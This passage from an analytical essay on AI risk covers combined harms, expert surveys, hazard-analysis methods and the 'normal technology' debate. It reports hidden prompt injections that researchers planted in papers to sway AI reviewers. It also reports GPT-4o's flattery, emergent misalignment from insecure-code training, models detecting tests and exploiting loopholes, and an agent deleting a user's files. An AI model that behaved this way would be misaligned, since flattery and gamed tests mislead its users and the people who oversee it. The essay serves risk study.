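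A committee that spent ten minutes on each pair would finish in 46 hours, and the triples would take about eight working weeks. But the types are very broad, and nobody would have known from "false information plus security flaws" to look for invented package names. Pairing the repository's 1,725 individual entries instead would give nearly 1.5 million pairs, which would take the committee more than a century at the same pace.

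In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) expect most real-world harms from AI to have a combination of causes. They cite the MIT repository as evidence that many documented risks fit no single category. The repository is weak support for this, because most of the entries its team could not classify were too vague or not risks. Cases like Lanyado's are better evidence.

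Combinations could also do damage on a much larger scale. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how several moderate harms might together lead to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. The model begins by assuming that no single government or company dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues a goal without limit. These assumptions set aside the most familiar stories of sudden AI takeover. Bales then makes three claims:

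- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
- Together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total will be large enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe.

Much of the argument depends on the second claim. Bales gives a few examples of pairs of harms, including cyberattacks that make it harder to keep knowledge of new weapons secret. Bales also argues more generally that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest, and describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as Covid did in British hospitals. Wealthy people could buy protection from the harms and so have less reason to use their power to reduce them. Disinformation could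 leave people unable to agree on what the problem is.

Harms can also reinforce each other in a loop. For instance, disinformation might damage the economy, and the resulting unemployment might make people more receptive to disinformation. Bales points out that such loops are most worrying when the effect fades slowly from one round to the next. If the first round does one unit of damage and each later round does half as much as the one before, the total approaches 2 units. If each later round does 90% as much, the total approaches 10, and if the damage doesn't shrink, the total grows without limit.

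From there, Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain lasting control over everyone else. Competition could push institutions to hand more and more decisions to AI, until people no longer steer society. Or a weakened society could fail to stop AI systems that seek power for themselves. The starting assumptions no longer apply at this stage, because they describe only the conditions that the crisis develops from.

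Bales aims to show only that the scenario is plausible enough to study, and compares the exercise to NASA engineers considering how a space mission could fail. Bales deliberately concentrates on cases that go badly, but notes that harms can also offset each other. A dramatic accident, for example, might lead to regulation that prevents others. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether interactions between harms will make things worse on balance. The best-supported part of the model is the idea that one emergency uses up the capacity to handle another. The claim that overloaded institutions could lead to permanent ruin is much more speculative, as Bales acknowledges, and societies have recovered from many periods of overload. Even without that claim, a catalogue that rates each harm separately will underestimate any harm that weakens the response to others.

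### People who adapt

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers posted online. The text was white or too small for a person to notice, and it instructed any AI system reading the paper to give it a positive review. Some scientists had begun using chatbots to review other people's work, and some authors had responded by hiding these instructions in their papers. One defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. Security researchers already listed hidden instructions as a type of attack, but few people designing a test in 2022 would have expected professors to be the attackers.

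Attackers can also make rare faults common. A one-in-10-million fault stays rare only while people come across it by chance. Once someone finds wording that reliably triggers it and posts it online, 10,000 people can copy it that afternoon. The maker's estimate of how often the fault occurs may then be badly wrong within a week of release, even if it was correct at the time.

People adapt to a technology even when they have no bad intentions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how drivers with more efficient engines drive more because each mile costs less, which can undo up to a third of the fuel saving. Similarly, if people respond to a more accurate AI model by asking it far more medical questions, the extra use could undo some of the safety gain.

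People adapt to warnings as well. A bank that hears about cloned voices may start calling customers back before it transfers their money. Voice fraud against that bank then falls, and criminals may move to another bank or try another method.

### Models that surprise their makers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. A few expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

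The risk was well known, since researchers had studied this habit, which they call sycophancy, since at least 2022. But OpenAI did not test for it in the checks that decided whether an update could be released. The timing and strength of the habit surprised the company, and a better checklist would probably have caught it.

A checklist would have been much less useful for anticipating the result that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The model then gave disturbing answers on subjects unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. A developer worried about this training data would have tested the model's code, and had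 no obvious reason to ask it about the future of humanity.

The cause of an unexpected fault can also be hard to find. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and Stilgoe reports that the company's engineers could not pinpoint where the problem lay. Google eventually dealt with the fault by stopping the software from using the label "gorilla" at all. Without knowing what caused a fault, engineers can't predict where else it might appear.

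Grey and Segerie add that new abilities often arrive sooner than experts expect. The mathematics forecasts of 2021 support this, although *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than actually occurred.

### How well the dilemma holds up

Leaded petrol does not fit easily into Collingridge's sequence of early ignorance and late knowledge, because doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In a history of leaded petrol for *Chemistry World*, Sutton describes how the engineer Thomas Midgley tried iodine, aniline and melted butter before settling on a lead compound to stop engines from misfiring. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) shows that other additives were workable and that the choice of lead was controversial at the time. Several American cities and states banned leaded petrol in the mid-1920s, but the bans did not last, and companies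 sold it somewhere in the world until 2021.

The early warnings about leaded petrol were right, and they came while it was still easy to replace. But industry had a strong interest in it, and Genus and Stirling recount how Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, came to dominate the evidence. Regulators relied on his findings to set a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. Eight centuries of Greek and Roman mining and smelting left at most 15% as much lead on the Greenland ice sheet as petrol additives have since the 1930s, according to figures in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

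Leaded petrol also shows that governments can change an entrenched technology, if slowly. After the United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters in about fifteen years. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a faster example. Tighter controls cut estimated deaths from American coal-fired power by 44%, from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010.

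The same article argues that a new technology need not bring unfamiliar dangers. If a factory using a new process burns fuel, engineers already know what the smoke will do. The harms that were hardest to foresee have come from new mechanisms, sometimes in old products. For decades, people thought the chlorine compounds in refrigerators were harmless, until chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. This distinction may explain why the 2018 report on malicious AI anticipated fraud so well, since criminals had been impersonating people for centuries before they had the new software.

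Aviation and nuclear power weaken the dilemma in a different way. Engineers could not predict every failure in these complicated systems, so they built in several layers of protection that did not depend on knowing which part would fail. This was feasible because a few skilled organisations ran the systems and almost everyone agreed that the dangers justified strict control. The article treats both as successes but cautions that a few decades without many deaths may not be long enough to prove that the risk of a rare disaster is under control.

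Other critics object to how Collingridge framed the problem. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that he was vague about what counts as "early" and "late". They also question the idea that a government steers technology from outside, since researchers and their funders make choices about its purpose from the start. Adam Thierer, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), finds "an air of technological determinism" in discussions of the dilemma, meaning a suggestion that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. This is a fair criticism of the strongest version of the dilemma, but Collingridge himself thought people could escape it by keeping their decisions easy to correct.

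The dilemma still describes a common difficulty, but it is more severe for some AI systems than for others. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it quickly, as OpenAI did after the flattering update. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Even a model that runs only on a company's own computers can soon become entrenched. GPT-4o had been available for about fifteen months when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, and users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

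### What better lists could fix

Better lists would help most with rare faults of a known kind. A list could give, for each risk, the expected number of uses per day and the highest fault rate that testing has not ruled out. A developer would then see that finding no faults in a million test conversations did not rule out thousands of failures a day. These figures would not help with a fault that nobody had thought to list.

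Lists could also help with some combinations of risks. A committee can work through 276 pairs of risk types, particularly if it starts with harms that weaken the response to other harms, as Bales suggests, but it cannot cover every combination of specific entries. For models that behave in surprising ways, a list is useful if developers repeat every test on it before each release. Doing this would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery. It would not have revealed the strange effects of training on insecure code, because nobody knew there was a connection to test.

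A list written before release will miss most unplanned uses, because they depend on ideas that users have not had yet. Frequent updates would shorten the time between the first harmful use and the first warning, but someone would still have to be harmed or notice the danger first. Adaptation by attackers is even harder to anticipate, because they can read the list and choose a method that isn't on it.

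## Will future harms be worse than those now visible?

A catalogue of AI risks will miss some serious harms and include some that never amount to much, as seems to have happened with AI in the 2024 elections. Anyone who expects future harms to be worse than those now visible therefore needs a further argument. The usual argument is that AI systems are becoming more capable, people are giving them more tasks and more authority, some harms are too slow to have shown up yet, and defences will not keep pace.

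Wider use could bring more harm even if models stopped improving, and even if each use became safer, as Mengesha and colleagues estimated for chatbot conversations about suicide.

### More capable models

The clearest recent sign of growing capability comes from computer security. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through the whole of a small, weakly defended one. By December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest network in every run they completed, according to its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That network had stronger security and no planted weaknesses, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every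 attempt at it. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A criminal using the public version against a well-run company would have none of these advantages. But the model's quickest run took a little over five hours and an estimated $50 of computing, so someone who got past the safeguards could afford to try many targets.

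Many people fear a similar jump in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The best direct evidence is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

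These results are compatible. A model hacking a network can retry a failed attempt within seconds, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to do delicate work by hand, which advice can only partly help with. The hacking study also tested what a model could do alone, while the laboratory study tested how much a model helped a person.

The trial's results may also be out of date, because it used models from mid-2025 and models can improve quickly. In computer security, they took only eight months to go from their first success on a weakly defended network to success on the hardest one. The trial was also fairly small. If the researchers split the novices evenly, each group had about 75 people, and a trial of that size will often miss a real difference of ten or fifteen percentage points. The trial is still good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers,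 but we can infer little from it about the models of December 2026.

Better models make fewer mistakes, so they do less harm through bad medical advice and faulty code. This is a reason to doubt that future harms will be worse, but it doesn't apply to misuse, because a fraudster also wants a model that makes fewer mistakes. Growing capability is therefore a stronger reason to expect more deliberate harm than to expect more accidents.

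### More tasks and more authority

By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably under 10% did. Many new users will probably speak languages and live in circumstances in which developers have tested AI least. Existing users are also giving AI more control, for instance by letting agents operate their computers.

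Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who examined the 2024 election deepfakes, doubt that people will carelessly hand over important decisions to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations first require a system to perform well on small tasks. They give the example of a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, they say, its makers will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory.

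Their essay also contains evidence against this. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors an overwhelming number of false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and other cautious organisations adopt complex AI slowly. But hospitals had started using the tool before anyone discovered how badly it worked.

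Small tasks may also become a less reliable test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test apart from real use, so a model could behave well on a small task and differently in a factory. Private users also don't have to run a trial. The Reddit user whose agent deleted their home directory had presumably given it access without one. The objection is persuasive for airlines and banks, which have regulators and a lot to lose, but much less so for individuals and small firms.

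### Harms that take time

Leaded petrol was on sale for decades before most countries acted on the damage it did. If AI is weakening people's skills or concentrating wealth in a few companies, four years may be too short to see it clearly.

Anyone who assumes that AI's worst harms are still building up can explain away any lack of evidence for them. Someone could have made the same assumption about email's worst effects on society in 1995, and could still make it now.

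The best way to test a prediction of slow harm is to name an early sign and a date. A person who thinks AI will close off careers in law could predict that firms will hire a third fewer junior lawyers by 2029, and drop the idea if they don't. Without such a sign, the slowness of a harm is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't make the harm more likely.

Unlike sudden harms, slow ones also leave time to respond, although an industry can use that time to defend its product, as the makers of leaded petrol did.

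### Whether defences keep pace

AI gives better tools to defenders as well as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company can use AI to search its own software for flaws and fix them before a criminal finds them. Google, for example, added language models to its tools for testing open-source software, which made them better at finding potential security problems. Email filters and browser warnings already stop many phishing messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

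But a company that finds a flaw still has to write a fix, and its customers have to install it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up to their essay, describes how slowly institutions make such changes. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising. The slow organisational change that delays the use of AI in hospitals and airports will also delay their defences, while criminal gangs do not have to wait for procurement approval. Criminals do have their own bottlenecks, such as finding buyers for stolen data and laundering the money.

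*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice implies that defences are not already keeping up, though they still could. This premise is the least certain of the four because it depends on what companies and governments decide to spend.

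### What four clean years prove

No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale of a million deaths, although people have used chatbots widely since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. To judge how reassuring this is, suppose that such a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of four years in a row without one is then (1 − *p*)^4.

| Chance of catastrophe each year | Chance of four clean years |
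|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 53% | 5% |

Statisticians commonly reject a value of *p* if it would have made the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^4 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, so four clean years rule out only annual chances above that. Counting the record as 1,461 clean days doesn't help, because the bound of about 0.2% a day compounds to the same 53% over a year. It would take about 28 clean years to bring the bound down to 10%, and about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

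The 53% figure is the highest value the record cannot exclude, and is not evidence that the danger is anywhere near that high. It depends only on the number of years without a catastrophe, so an electric toothbrush sold for four years without causing one would get the same bound. If anything, the clean years are slight evidence that the danger from AI is lower. Someone who at first thought a 1% annual chance and a 25% annual chance equally likely should now think the lower figure about three times as likely as the higher.

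The calculation also assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same every year. But models have changed so much that past years are a poor guide to the next one. The models of 2023, for example, could not have broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest network. Suppose the chance was 0.5% in the first year and tripled every year after that, to 1.5%, 4.5% and 13.5%. Four years without a catastrophe would still have been 81% likely, yet the chance in the fifth year would be about 40%. If defences improved faster than the models, the chance next year might instead be lower than in any year so far.

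The absence of a harm so far is much more informative if the harm was expected to be frequent. If someone had predicted in 2022 that AI would cause a major power cut every month, four years without one would have refuted the prediction.

### What 272 experts expect

When records provide so little information, researchers often ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the 24 risk types in the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

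For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 15 points on "catastrophic" estimated a 15% chance of an outcome that bad. "Substantial" meant up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1–100 million, and "severe" meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

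The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table lists the five risks that the experts rated most severe overall.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
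|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%.

These figures are startling, but the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't refute them. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, and at that rate four years without a catastrophe would be 82% likely. However, the figures depend heavily on who answered and on what the scale counted as a catastrophe.

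Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as work on AI safety or governance, or three substantial publications on AI risk. The researchers sent 826 trackable invitations, and 163 people responded by completing the survey. The others presumably came through professional networks or an open self-nomination form. People who worry about AI are more likely to choose such a career and to fill in such a form. Participants rated only the risks they knew best, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.

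The financial threshold of $100 billion is easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would equate to over $10 trillion, about a hundred times the financial threshold. And if the experts added up losses over five years, $100 billion is only $20 billion a year, roughly the total losses that victims of online crime reported to the FBI in 2025. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe from false information at 12.8% may have been thinking of losses from many bad decisions rather than mass death.

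The researchers originally set the threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion. They raised it after a trial with six experts, because some of the risks already seemed to cost more than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale between "severe" and "catastrophic", and a loss of $50 billion falls into it.

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. If four experts say 2% and a fifth says 92%, the average is 20%, though none of them gave that estimate. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes.

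The 18 risks can't be combined into one probability without knowing how closely they are linked. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they tended to happen together, it could be far lower. The expected number of risks that reach catastrophic scale is the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the risks are linked. The panel's averages, which are 10% or more for 18 risks and 5% or more for another six, therefore imply that about two or more of the 24 should be expected to reach that scale by late 2030 without new precautions, although a single disaster might count under several headings.

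A person's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about a fifth of the things they call 20% likely happen. Nobody can check this yet for these experts, and the study describes its figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". It notes that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The researchers found their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that margin would allow the real figure to be 2% where the experts estimated 20%.

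Even the ranking is somewhat uncertain, because the top five risks practically tied, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point severity scale. When the experts named their three greatest concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity. The study's most useful finding may be the difference between the scenarios. The experts thought that ordinary precautions would reduce every risk and nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from the top two, but each expert had to imagine what those precautions would be.

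### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think that probabilities like these have no proper basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of millions of drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their numbers as personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

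Their own view rests on how technologies spread. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the building of products, the decision to use those products and the wider changes that follow. Most harm comes from use, so a sudden advance in a laboratory does not bring a sudden increase in harm. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. AI seems to have spread much faster, but a survey in August 2024 found that although 40% of American adults used generative AI, this use took up only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

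AI systems learn more slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but took over two decades because they had to practise on real roads without killing people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary regulation to work. Companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as American steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms did until rules made them pay for the damage. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been careful and has done better than Cruise, which lost its licence. They concede that regulation has worked less well for social media, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a harm than that a car did.

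Of the catastrophes it discusses, "AI as Normal Technology" takes least seriously the one in which an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions. It calls this a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the question. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled it out. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement made now could tell us whether one will happen. The asteroid comparison is a good one, but it doesn't make speculative risks unimportant, since astronomers took the 2% chance seriously enough to point more telescopes at the asteroid.

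Although the essay calls AI a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to worsen inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press, much as the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and overcrowded cities. If AI is a normal technology, they write, these harms become far more important than the catastrophic risks. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that nobody can predict AI's social effects even three to five years ahead, and that the harm from AI companions and flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise.

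Slow diffusion is therefore an argument against sudden disaster, but it supports the claim that future harms will be greater than today's. If people used AI for at most 3.5% of working hours in 2024 and eventually use it for 30%, use will have grown more than eightfold, and harm per hour would have to fall by almost 90% for total harm to stay the same. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree sharply with those who expect catastrophe about how fast and how severe the harm will be, but both sides expect more of it than we now see.

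The case has two limits that its proponents acknowledge. It leaves out military AI, even though weapons are part of one of the two risks the Delphi panel thought most likely to become catastrophic. It also depends on slow adoption in areas where mistakes are serious. In 2025, its proponents had seen no example of rapid adoption in those areas, and they named the pace of adoption as something to keep watching.

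In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. Rapid progress in AI therefore does not by itself refute them. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

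*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will go on behaving like electricity. The objection is logically sound, because slow and accelerating changes can look alike in their early years. But it gives no particular reason to expect acceleration, and past technologies are at least some evidence about the next one.

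### Are the catastrophic claims too speculative?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticise the academic literature on existential risk from AI more broadly. They searched two indexes of scholarly publications in September 2024, found 233 items and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers for close reading. They concluded that the papers made "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Many defined dangerous AI by comparing it with people or by assuming that it would become conscious. One predicted that AI would develop motives once it was aware of its "own mortality". Few discussed who owns the computers and data centres, or how governments and large companies might shape what happens.

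A danger can be real even if the arguments for it are weak. The complaint applies best to stories of a conscious machine that seizes power, and hardly at all to misuse, since a model can break into a network without being conscious. Bareis and colleagues considered only peer-reviewed work because they wanted to judge the most rigorous part of the debate, but much recent research on AI safety appears first as preprints and blog posts. They also did their search before the security and biology results of 2026. The review gives good reason to distrust much of the older academic writing on AI takeover, but it can't settle how likely a catastrophe is.

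Researchers who study present harms and those who study future ones seldom test each other's claims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The ethics papers focused more on injustice and already observable harm, while the safety papers tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and placed 95.4% in the lowest category. Only 59 papers engaged seriously with the disagreements and tried to bring the two fields' problems together.

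## Which methods look for harms that are on no list?

Several leading AI companies describe in their safety frameworks how they identify risks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that these frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) designed the catalogue in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* for use as a checklist. They argue that going through such a list makes engineers much less likely to overlook a risk, but warn that the list is not exhaustive. They see experienced specialists as another safeguard, because specialists can connect a new situation with past incidents.

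Older industries such as aviation and nuclear power have more methodical ways to look for harms that aren't on a list. Depending on the method, the analyst starts from a harm and traces its causes, or starts from the system and asks what could go wrong.

### Working backwards from a harm

In a fishbone diagram, an analyst writes an unwanted event at the head of a fish and draws the possible causes as bones leading to it. If the event is a chatbot giving a child dangerous advice, the main bones might be the training data, the age checks and the tests before release. Smaller bones show what could lie behind each cause, such as testers who wrote every question as an adult would. A fault tree is a more formal version, in which engineers work back from a failure to the faults that could produce it.

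Methods that start with a named harm and work backward to its causes can't find a new harm, but they can find new ways for a known one to happen. They might have helped with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which predicted attacks on AI systems but not prompt injection.

In a review cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett find fishbone diagrams useful when the sources of an AI risk are very uncertain. They caution that the diagrams are poorly suited to cases where causes and effects feed back on each other, as when two companies each rush a release because the other is rushing.

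### Starting from the system

Hazard identification, or HAZID, is a structured form of brainstorming. Early in a project, people from different departments go through the planned system and record its hazards, the events that could trigger them, the likely consequences and the existing safeguards. In a related exercise, the structured what-if technique, the leader uses prompt words such as "timing" and "amount" to stop the group from returning to familiar worries. For an app that reminds patients to take their pills, "amount" might lead someone to ask what happens if the reminder comes twice, and the group might then realise that a forgetful patient could take a double dose. Such a session costs little and can cover a lot of ground, but it can identify only the hazards that someone in the group can imagine.

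System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which researchers developed at MIT, takes much longer. It is meant for accidents in which every part works as designed and the trouble comes from how the parts interact. It has four stages:

1. The analyst lists the losses that the system's stakeholders would find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.
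3. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could create a hazard if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. The analyst works out how each of these unsafe commands could come about.

The third stage is the most useful for finding unlisted harms, because the analyst has to examine commands that nobody thinks of as dangerous. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, reports that the method can detect sources of harm in the development and operation of a system. But the method is not fully open-ended, because every later stage depends on the list of losses made in the first.

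According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the cost of STPA, not doubt about its value, limits its use. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models to help engineers with the third and fourth stages. This would save time on the longest lists, but people would still have to decide whose losses count.

Scenario analysis can also work forwards: the analyst assumes some change, such as AI tutors in every school, and works out what would follow and who would suffer. The analyst can extend current trends for the next year or two, but must invent a credible story for the longer term, as Daniel Kokotajlo did in 2021 when he imagined chatbots becoming people's friends. A story can reveal consequences that a list of separate risks would not, but it explores only the futures its author chooses. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song,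 Xue et al., 2025) calls forecasting AI's effects on society one of the most central goals of risk assessment and a very challenging one.

### Putting numbers on the pathways

Engineers at nuclear power stations use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely each chain of events is to damage the reactor core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have produced a version for general-purpose AI. Assessors work through a taxonomy whose four main branches cover the system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and settings through which it acts, and the parts of life it affects.

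Assessors take one aspect of a system at a time and imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, with everything else unchanged. For a chatbot's ability to form emotional bonds, they would have to consider users who were as attached to the chatbot as to a close friend. The assessors then write out the steps from each aspect to a possible harm, estimate the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

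Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm. They chose breadth over depth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors can use their taxonomy to decide where to look, but the hazards at its most detailed level are only examples, so assessors still have to think of the hazards that fit their own system and add them.

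The final numbers may not show what the assessors missed. Suppose they find ten pathways to a disaster, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance per year, for a total of about 1 in 10,000. If they have overlooked an eleventh with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year, the true risk is about eleven times their estimate.

### Looking outside, and probing the model

Horizon scanning is a search for early signs of change. Scanners read widely, for instance in patent filings, specialist journals and online forums, and collect developments that few people in their own field have noticed. They score each one for novelty and possible impact, argue about the scores, and keep a short list to follow up. Scanners can start without a particular harm or system in mind, but they can find a problem only if somebody has left a trace of it in a source they read.

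In red teaming, testers deliberately attack or misuse an AI system to see what it will do. They usually work from a list of dangers, but in open-ended red teaming they do not restrict themselves to set categories. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that both the developer's staff and outsiders do open-ended red teaming, and that developers promise not to suppress the outsiders' findings. Serious findings would then go through several rounds of review, perhaps starting with a fishbone diagram.

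Their example of a possible discovery concerns models that can read very long documents. In an earlier threat model, a company might have assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only through what it had learned in training. Testers could then find that it can also help by reading material a user supplies. The harm was already on the list, but the route to it was new, and the company would have to revise its assessment if it had checked only what the model had learned in training.

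Open-ended testing can reveal behaviour that nobody predicted. It is much weaker evidence when it reveals nothing, because testers often can't tell whether they have found everything a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in tests more often, which makes it harder to trust a test that finds no problems. Testers also see only what a model does during a session, so they are unlikely to discover what happens to people who use it for a year.

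### Retiring a companion chatbot

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot that has become expensive to run. Many users are attached to it, and the managers plan to switch it off. An analyst applies STPA to the plan.

At the first stage, the analyst asks which losses would be unacceptable, and to whom. If the analyst thinks only of the company, the list might contain lost subscriptions, lawsuits and leaked conversations. Users' grief should come up at this stage, and it will if the analyst counts users as stakeholders and knows that some of them treat the chatbot as a friend or partner. Omitting it is hard to correct later, because the analyst counts a command as unsafe only if it could lead to a listed hazard.

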